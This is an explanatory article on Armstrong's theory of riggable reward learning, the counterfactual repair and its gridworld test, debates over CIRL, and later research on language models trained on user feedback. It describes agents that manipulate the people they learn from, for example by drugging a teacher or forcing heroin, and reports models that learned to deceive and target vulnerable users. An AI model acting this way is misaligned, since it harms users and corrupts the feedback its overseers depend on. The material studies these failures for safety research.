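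Armstrong compares this with a house haunted by a ghost that has an opinion about the child's career. Once the child chooses a parent, the ghost possesses that parent and answers for them. If the ghost is equally likely to favour either career, each parent is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", as before. But there are only two environments, one for each opinion the ghost might hold, and the process is uninfluenceable. If the child finds the *ghost's* diary, its expectations about both parents' answers change together, so it gains nothing by choosing between them.

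The ghost story keeps the original reward functions but changes the explanation of where the answers come from. Theorem 4's construction can keep the four original environments but has to change the reward functions. Neither approach helps if the child's parents are real and keep actual diaries. Armstrong had anticipated this argument in *Uninfluenceable learning agents*, which describes an uninfluenceable process as unriggable with respect to all background information about the universe.

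### Sacrificing reward with certainty

The lever robot's most serious fault was choosing a plan that was certain to do worse than another plan under every candidate reward function. The 2020 paper calls this sacrificing reward with certainty, and Proposition 6 rules it out for unriggable processes, using the same threshold argument as for the robot. This guarantee is modest because it still allows the chess player to lose on purpose, since losing is better than winning under one of its two reward functions.

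A riggable process has no such guarantee. In the earlier example, the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father will say "doctor". Suppose asking the mother now carries a penalty of 1 under both reward functions.

| Correct reward function | Ask the mother | Ask the father |
|---|---|---|
| R_B | 9 | 10 |
| R_D | 0 | 1 |

Asking the father is better by 1 in both rows. But the child will end up with R_B if it asks its mother and R_D if it asks its father, so it expects a reward of 9 from asking its mother and 1 from asking its father, and it asks its mother. It would do so for any penalty below 9 on asking her.

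Theorem 7 generalises the example. A learning process is riggable if and only if some *relabelling* of its reward functions would make the agent's best policy sacrifice reward with certainty. A relabelling replaces each candidate function with another and keeps the probabilities unchanged. It must preserve mixtures, so a half-and-half mixture of two functions becomes a half-and-half mixture of their replacements.

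To prove this, Armstrong and colleagues take the last point in an episode at which rigging is still possible. There, some action *a* leads on average to one reward function and another action *b* to a different one. They relabel the functions so that each gives exactly 1 more reward after *b* than after *a*, and zero if the agent takes any other action there. They then set the overall level of each function so that the one the agent expects after *a* gives 1 for taking *a*, and the one it expects after *b* gives 0 for taking *b*. The agent therefore takes *a*, although *b* would have given more reward under every function. Conversely, relabelling can't make an unriggable process riggable, so Proposition 6 rules out the sacrifice for unriggable processes.

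The theorem shows only that a harmful relabelling exists. The actual reward functions may be harmless, as they are for the child when there is no penalty. Asking either parent then gives a reward of 10 under R_B and 1 under R_D, so the child rigs its learning without sacrificing any reward. The relabelling in the proof also discards everything the original functions rewarded. A riggable process is therefore unsafe for some set of goals, but its designer still has to check whether the intended goals are among them.

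### Learning what would have been learned

The paper's repair works on any learning process. The designer picks a fixed default policy, and the agent tries to learn what the original process would have concluded if the agent had followed that policy.

Armstrong and colleagues explain this with the example of a reward function in an envelope. If an agent is told to maximise the reward that someone wrote there an hour ago, its process is uninfluenceable, because it can't change the past. If the instruction refers to whatever will be in the envelope an hour from now, the agent can write its own reward, so the process is highly riggable. The repaired instruction refers to the reward that *would have been* in the envelope in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still put its own message inside, but it learns nothing from this about what would otherwise have been there.

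Formally, if π is now the default policy, the new rule assigns probabilities to reward functions in each environment μ as follows:

η_π(R; μ) = Σ over h_n of P(h_n | π, μ) × P(R | h_n, ρ)

The first factor is the probability that the default policy would have produced the history h_n, and the second is what the original process would have output given that history. The agent's real actions don't appear in either factor. If the default is to ask the mother, the child's correct reward function is the one she would name, and asking the father only provides evidence about what she would say.

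The designer chooses the default policy, which could be to do nothing, as in the envelope example, or to gather information. A policy devoted entirely to gathering information might be dangerous to carry out, but here the agent only has to work out what it would have learned by following it.

The paper's appendix gives a purely algebraic alternative, which adds correction terms to the reward functions so that their average no longer depends on the policy. This makes the process unriggable but not necessarily uninfluenceable, and it can again produce odd functions such as 3/2 R − 1/2 R′.

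*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) assesses the counterfactual repair within a wider theory of agents that interfere with their own rewards. In one example, an agent starts with a reward function that wrongly favours rocks over diamonds. It can visit its user, who will correct the error, or it can change the settings on its own so that rocks and diamonds both count. If the default policy is to go to the user and stay there, an agent that knows how the user makes corrections can predict the correction and will collect diamonds.

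That prediction has to be accurate. Everitt and colleagues note that the agent can learn to make it if the processes that determine the reward function are stable and work the same way in the real and hypothetical worlds. Making it may take a lot of computation. The agent also still has an incentive to learn what its reward function would have been, and it might do so by unacceptable means, such as forcibly interrogating the user.

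### The gridworld test

Armstrong and colleagues tested the repair on a grid four squares wide and three high. The agent starts in the middle row, with its father one square west and its mother two squares east. Money lies one square north and a stethoscope one square south. The money is worth 10 under R_B, the stethoscope is worth 1 under R_D, and each turn subtracts 0.1 under both. Entering a parent's square counts as asking, and only the first answer matters. Unlike the child in the original example, the agent can also go straight to the money or the stethoscope without asking, and it then gives R_B and R_D equal weight. The episode ends when the agent reaches either object or walks into a wall.

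The researchers compared a standard agent, which used this learning process unchanged, with a counterfactual agent, whose default policy was to walk east to the mother and then into the wall. Both agents used Q-learning, with a random exploratory move 10% of the time and at most ten steps per episode. They ran the training 1,000 times for each set-up and took the mother's answer as correct when calculating the true rewards.

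| What the agent believes about its parents | Standard agent's plan | Standard agent's own estimate | Standard agent's true reward | Counterfactual agent's true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says "banker", father says "doctor" | Ask the mother, take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say "doctor" | Take the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four pairs of answers equally likely | Ask the father, obey | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
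| Parents agree, either answer equally likely | Ask the father, obey | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

Even when the standard agent knows that the mother will say "banker", it takes four extra turns to go and hear her, because its learning process responds only to answers it has received. Each turn carries a penalty of 0.1, so going straight to the money would be better by 0.4 under *both* reward functions. An ordinary per-turn penalty is therefore enough to make the agent sacrifice reward with certainty.

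If both parents would say "doctor", the standard agent avoids asking them. Asking would commit it to the stethoscope, which would give a reward of at most 0.7 after the trip to the father. If it stays undecided, it can count half the value of the money.

When all four pairs of answers are equally likely, the agent asks its father because he is nearer. The parents disagree half the time, and the agent then gets the wrong object and a true reward of −0.3. Its average reward is 2.45, well below the 4.9 it would get, by the mother's standard, if it took the money without asking anyone. The counterfactual agent asks the mother and averages 5.0, just above that 4.9. If she stood one square further away, asking her would bring 4.8, and this agent too would do better to take the money unasked.

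All of these values follow from simple arithmetic on a twelve-square grid, so the test adds little evidence about which policies are best. It does show that a standard training method finds the bad policies without help, and that the repair removes them here. The comparison also favours the counterfactual agent by design, since the researchers made its default policy the standard of correctness. With all four pairs equally likely, the standard agent would get 5.2 and the counterfactual agent only 2.25 if the father's answer were the correct one. The repair stops the agent from choosing its own authority, but the designer still has to choose the right one. The agents also did not have to work out what a real person would have said in different circumstances, because the priors and the default policy supplied the information they needed.

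Armstrong and colleagues recognise that their conditions are hard to apply outside such a grid. If the learning process is "ask a parent", someone has to define "asking" and "parent" in terms the machine can use. They also expect that any process humans can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers who want either condition must define a great deal rigorously in advance. The counterfactual repair has the same problem. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent using it may ignore a real correction to its reward function if people would not have made that correction under the default policy, and that people often discover what needs correcting only by watching the agent act. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that future research look for compromise processes that are "almost unriggable" but easier to specify and to change during use.

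## Objections and replies, 2016 to 2026: would a well-built learner rig?

Critics of Armstrong's account have asked why anyone would build a riggable learner. Their usual alternative is *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL), which Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell proposed. The podcast AXRP (2021) discusses it under its later name, assistance games.

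CIRL treats a person and a machine as partners in a game. In each state s, both choose an action and receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where a_H is the person's action and a_R is the machine's. The parameter θ stands for what the person wants. It stays the same throughout the game, and only the person knows it. The machine never sees the reward. It starts with a prior over θ and updates it based on what the person does.

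### Preferences as a hidden cause

Armstrong (2016), in *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*, argued that such a machine would still have reason to manipulate people. If it assumes that people are perfectly rational, and can predict and steer what they do, it could force someone to confirm whichever reward function is easiest to maximise. Armstrong thought giving the machine several models of human irrationality would not help, because it could steer its choice among the models in the same way.

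Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied in the comments that an implementation would have to be contrived to have this problem. In the usual Bayesian approach, a person's preferences are a hidden cause of what they say, and those preferences are already settled when the machine starts. The machine may be able to change what the person says, but if it accounts for its own influence, it won't treat those words as good evidence of the person's preferences.

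The algebra behind this is short. For any policy π,

Σ over h of P(h | π) × P(θ | h) = Σ over h of P(θ) × P(h | θ, π) = P(θ)

The first step is Bayes' rule, and the second holds because the probabilities of all possible histories add up to 1. The result doesn't depend on the policy, so the machine can't expect to shift its own beliefs about θ, which makes its learning process unriggable. The process is also uninfluenceable, because θ is a fact that the machine's actions don't change.

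Christiano argued that even a badly wrong model would not bring back the incentive to manipulate. Suppose the machine believes that people always report their preferences correctly, and it could easily make someone say that they like death. If it doesn't realise that its action would produce those words, it will believe them, but it has no reason to produce them. If it does realise this, it won't believe them. Christiano saw only two ways manipulation could arise. A designer could write the updating rule directly, such as "believe whatever people say", or make the preferences depend on the machine's actions. He didn't expect anyone to do either.

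Armstrong answered that most proposals for value learning violate Christiano's assumption, and that he had yet to see a decent Bayesian one. He also objected that a fixed average belief is not enough. A machine that forces someone to answer a question at random can leave the average unchanged, even though the answer no longer depends on what the person wants.

Ryan Carey makes the same point with a comparison to medical treatments, whose effects can be large for individual patients even when they cancel out on average. The comparison also explains why the child's unriggable process becomes riggable once the child finds its mother's diary. Learning more is like looking at a smaller group of patients, where the effects may no longer cancel out, unless the treatment affects nobody in the first place.

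### The heroin example

The commenter jessicata tested Armstrong's claim with a numerical example. A machine can give a person heroin, and it assigns a 40% probability to the person liking it. Giving heroin is worth +5 if the person likes it and −5 if they don't, and withholding it is worth 0 either way. Afterwards, the person says whether they like heroin, even if they weren't given any. In the machine's model, this report is correct 80% of the time.

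Giving the heroin is therefore worth 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × (−5) = −1. The machine would learn just as much from the report without giving any, so it gives none.

jessicata then tried to reconstruct the machine that Armstrong had in mind, and arrived at one with two separate models. The first predicts behaviour accurately, so it forecasts that a person given heroin will say they like it. The second, with its 80% reliability, turns reports into beliefs about preferences. jessicata gave a formula for this machine without working out its result, but the figures above are enough to do so. Under the second model, a "yes" has probability 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44, and hearing one raises the probability that the person likes heroin to 0.32/0.44, or about 73%.

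| Report after heroin | Belief that the person likes it | Value of the heroin | Chance of this report, one model | Chance of this report, two models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 73% | +2.3 | 44% | 100% |
| "No" | 14% | −3.6 | 56% | 0% |

With one model, the two values average to −1 and the two beliefs average to 40%, as they should. With two models, the machine calculates an expected value of +2.3 and gives the heroin. Any predicted chance of a "yes" above about 61% is enough for it to do so.

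jessicata objected that nobody had advocated such a design. Christiano also found it odd, and asked why a designer would plan with one model and interpret people with another.

Armstrong rejected the reconstruction. His machine models people as always acting optimally. It correctly predicts that someone given heroin will take more and that someone left alone will not. One fixed preference explains both: people like heroin *if someone forces it on them*. The machine's predictions are all accurate, and it has no second model to exploit.

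Whether the learner would then use force depends on how much satisfying the person is worth with and without forced heroin, which people's behaviour can't show. Suppose it is worth 100 after forced heroin and 1 without it, or the other way round. The person's best choices are the same in both cases, because they never choose between being forced and being left alone. Armstrong later made this point more formally about CIRL, where the prior has to settle which situation is better. The person might settle it instead by objecting beforehand, but only if they could foresee the manipulation.

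This version avoids Christiano's objection, but it also describes a different fault. Under the definitions Armstrong published later, a machine convinced of this strange preference is wrong about people but is not rigging anything, because its goal is fixed.

### An estimator and an actor

In a discussion with Armstrong in May 2020, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah compared two designs. In the first, an *estimator* updates its probabilities over reward functions, assuming that people are noisily rational, meaning that they usually choose what is better for them but sometimes make mistakes. A separate *actor*, with an accurate model of the world, maximises the reward that the estimator will report at the end. Shah agreed that this actor would rig the estimator. It would give someone heroin because it could predict that they would then ask for more and that the estimator would treat the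 request as evidence that they liked it.

In the second design, the designers find the best policy for an assistance game that makes the same mistake about people, and use it in the real world. The result could still be terrible. The machine might give someone heroin to find out whether they like it, hear them ask for more, and keep supplying it. But it wouldn't give the first dose *in order to* get the request, because preferences can't change partway through an episode of the game it was designed for. If preferences do change in reality, the machine's behaviour depends on how the policy carries over to a situation the game left out.

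Armstrong's value function V can describe either design. If the designer can choose any rule for ρ, the predictions about the world in V can correspond to Shah's actor and ρ to his estimator. An uninfluenceable process rules out this mismatch, because it derives its beliefs about the goal from the same probabilities over environments that the agent uses to make predictions.

A commenter under *Reward function learning* suggested in 2018 that separation might remove the incentive to manipulate, since a machine that never models how its actions affect people's answers has no reason to change them. The separation would have to be more complete than in Shah's first design, where the actor and estimator are separate systems but the actor can predict the estimator's output and gains from changing it.

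One of Armstrong's replies to Shah was that a riggable process can look like ordinary updating. For example, "Start at 50–50 between cake and death, then update on what the programmer says" has a prior and an update rule, but the machine can choose what the programmer says.

He also argued that a single Bayesian agent can behave in the same way if it believes in a *compound* reward function, such as one that rewards cake if the human says "cake" and death if the human says "death". Designers can't simply forbid compound functions, because some are reasonable. For example, an operation may be good if the patient consents and bad otherwise. People want food when hungry but not when full, and "reduce hunger" is a simple description of the same preference.

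A machine can also rig its learning without one part of it misleading another. Suppose both parts correctly predict that a person will refuse heroin if asked first but will want it if drugged first. Both can then use a reward function that favours heroin for people who were drugged before anyone asked them.

Armstrong's remaining example is about preferences that really change. Someone feels sick at the thought of strawberries, but would come to love them after trying them a few times. Most people would let an AI gently suggest strawberries, but wouldn't want it to force heroin on anyone or to prevent every change of taste. For a sufficiently powerful AI, though, arguing and forcing may be almost the same thing, so the learning rule has to contain human judgements about the difference.

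Shah accepted much of this. He agreed that the prior and the update rule need care, and said that assistance games are far from able to handle people who form new preferences. He claimed only that the best policy for an assistance game won't rig learning relative to that game's own prior. Armstrong acknowledged that he had misunderstood Shah, and agreed that there is no rigging if the prior and the updates concern things the AI cannot influence.

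They therefore agree that an ideal Bayesian learner with a fixed hidden goal would not rig its learning. The difficulty is building one with a correct model of people. In 2016, jessicata pointed out that data alone may never provide that model, because someone who likes apples behaves just like someone who dislikes them but irrationally acts as if they liked them. Christiano also doubted that anyone would manage to specify how behaviour depends on preferences. That is a serious problem for CIRL, but a machine with the wrong model can go wrong without any incentive to manipulate what it learns.

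### Rewarding smiles

The example of the agent that drugs its teacher to produce smiles came from a comment by Koen Holtman under *Learning and manipulating learning*. Holtman, who also works on mathematical safety conditions for AI agents, called the 2020 paper's mathematical approach most likely a dead end in the same comment.

This goes further than Armstrong's warning about the robot that learns what an infant wants, because that robot has only learned the wrong fact, while the smile agent pursues its goal by changing a person. Holtman suggested representing the teacher's mind separately from the rest of the environment, so that a safety condition could cover the agent's incentive to act on that mind.

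Holtman also worried that if an agent can obviously influence its reward function, a prior that makes the process uninfluenceable may contain very strange assumptions about the world that could make the agent unsafe or wasteful. He looked for a toy example that made this clear and didn't find one. The impossible environments in the 2020 paper, where a child's choice changes what its parents have already written, at least show how strange such assumptions can get.

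Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter's theory of reward tampering makes part of the separation Holtman wanted. It divides each observation into *data*, which inform the agent about its reward function, and *states*, which the reward function scores. The user's true reward function affects only the data.

Armstrong worked out how to translate between his theory and Everitt and Hutter's. He first extended ρ and the reward functions to partial histories. Their rule for estimating a reward function from data then corresponds to ρ, and their environment and the user's true reward function together correspond to his environment μ. If the process is uninfluenceable, the pair (μ, η) corresponds to their pair as a whole but not member by member, because μ contains more information than their environment and η contains less than the user's reward function.

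Armstrong and colleagues describe riggability as similar to what Everitt and Hutter call a feedback tampering incentive. They also classify both of Everitt and Hutter's fixes, uninfluenceable reward modelling and counterfactual reward modelling, as uninfluenceable under their own definition.

The distinction between data and states clarifies the smile problem. If a smile is the teacher's answer to a question about the goal, drugging the teacher corrupts the data, and conditions on how the agent learns its goal address this kind of interference. But if the reward function scores smiles themselves, drugging the teacher just brings about a high-scoring state, which no such condition will prevent.

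### Systems trained on people's reactions

Language models trained on users' approval closely resemble the smile agent. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) used reinforcement learning to train language models on feedback from simulated users, in settings meant to resemble practical use. The models reliably learned to get good feedback through extreme forms of manipulation and deception.

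The models did so even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to these tactics. They learned to identify and target those users while behaving properly with everyone else, which made the problem harder to detect. Targeting also removes a check on manipulation. If a model had to treat everyone alike, manipulation would increase its total reward only if it gained more than 49 times as much from each vulnerable user as it lost from each of the others, but once it can tell them apart, any gain from the vulnerable users is enough.

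This is good evidence that training can produce manipulation without anyone asking for it. It is less direct evidence for Armstrong's theory, because the models were not learning a reward function while they acted. The users' feedback *was* the reward. Other systems that learn from people differ from the theory in similar ways:

| System | Source of the reward | Can its actions change the reward rule it is pursuing? |
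|---|---|---|
| Gridworld agent of Armstrong and colleagues | A function that depends on a parent's answer | Yes |
| Agent trained on a frozen reward model | A function learned from people beforehand | No |
| Recommender trained on clicks | Users' clicks | No, but it can change what users click on |
| Williams and Carroll's language models | Simulated users' feedback | No, but they can change the feedback |

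Only the gridworld agent matches the formalism exactly. An agent trained on a frozen reward model may exploit the model's mistakes, but it can't rig the model. If developers keep updating the model with feedback on what the agent does, the agent's actions affect its later goals. It then has an incentive to steer those goals if training credits it for reward earned after the updates.

Freezing the reward model doesn't make a system neutral about people's preferences, however. Carroll and colleagues argue that a system that learns a reward model and then optimises it can end up serving people's initial preferences. They imagine a therapy chatbot trained on the preferences of a user, Charlie, who at first approves of his unhealthy ways of thinking. The chatbot may keep encouraging these, even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them.

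Carroll and colleagues drop the assumption on which Christiano and Shah relied. In CIRL, θ never changes. In their model, a *dynamic reward Markov decision process*, it can change at every step, and the machine's action a_t helps to determine how:

T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t)

This is the probability of the next state and the person's next set of standards, given the current state, the current standards and the action. Even perfectly coherent beliefs about every θ might not determine which one a machine should serve. Carroll and colleagues call a situation *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is best by all the standards the person might come to hold.

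The mathematics can't always resolve the ambiguity. Carroll and colleagues keep the structure of the case of Bob and the conspiracy theories but change the story, and in some versions the same influence seems desirable. Armstrong's example of strawberries and heroin raises the same difficulty. Carroll and colleagues also compare eight ways of choosing whose standards count, and find that each one either risks harmful influence or is so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable policy. These conclusions come from analysis and small worked examples, so they show what each objective would reward but not how often trained systems would act on it. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously hopeful, since people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of changing preferences.

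More recent work applies the concern to systems that learn about individual users. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) favours such systems, but warns that a model which understands a user's values, biases and emotional weaknesses is also well equipped to manipulate that user. The model could gradually shift the user's preferences in commercially or politically useful directions while appearing to serve them, which the paper calls "preference laundering".

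*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting this influence directly. The system aims at a person's true well-being over the whole interaction, which it can only estimate. Meta-preferences restrict which policies it may use and how far it may shift the person's preferences or beliefs. This is close to Armstrong's suggestion of accepting a little rigging and keeping it under control. Designers must still decide what counts as a shift and how much is too much.

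It also resembles a view that Christiano cautiously attributed to Stuart Russell in the 2016 discussion, that people have preferences about how to deliberate and a machine should learn and follow those. For example, someone might welcome a good argument for trying strawberries but reject being forced to take heroin, whatever they would say afterwards. If such higher-level preferences are stable, they could serve as the fixed hidden cause on which Christiano's argument depends. Armstrong had doubts about this too, and he had warned in his original post that a machine with explicit meta-preferences would face the same pressure to manipulate what it learned.
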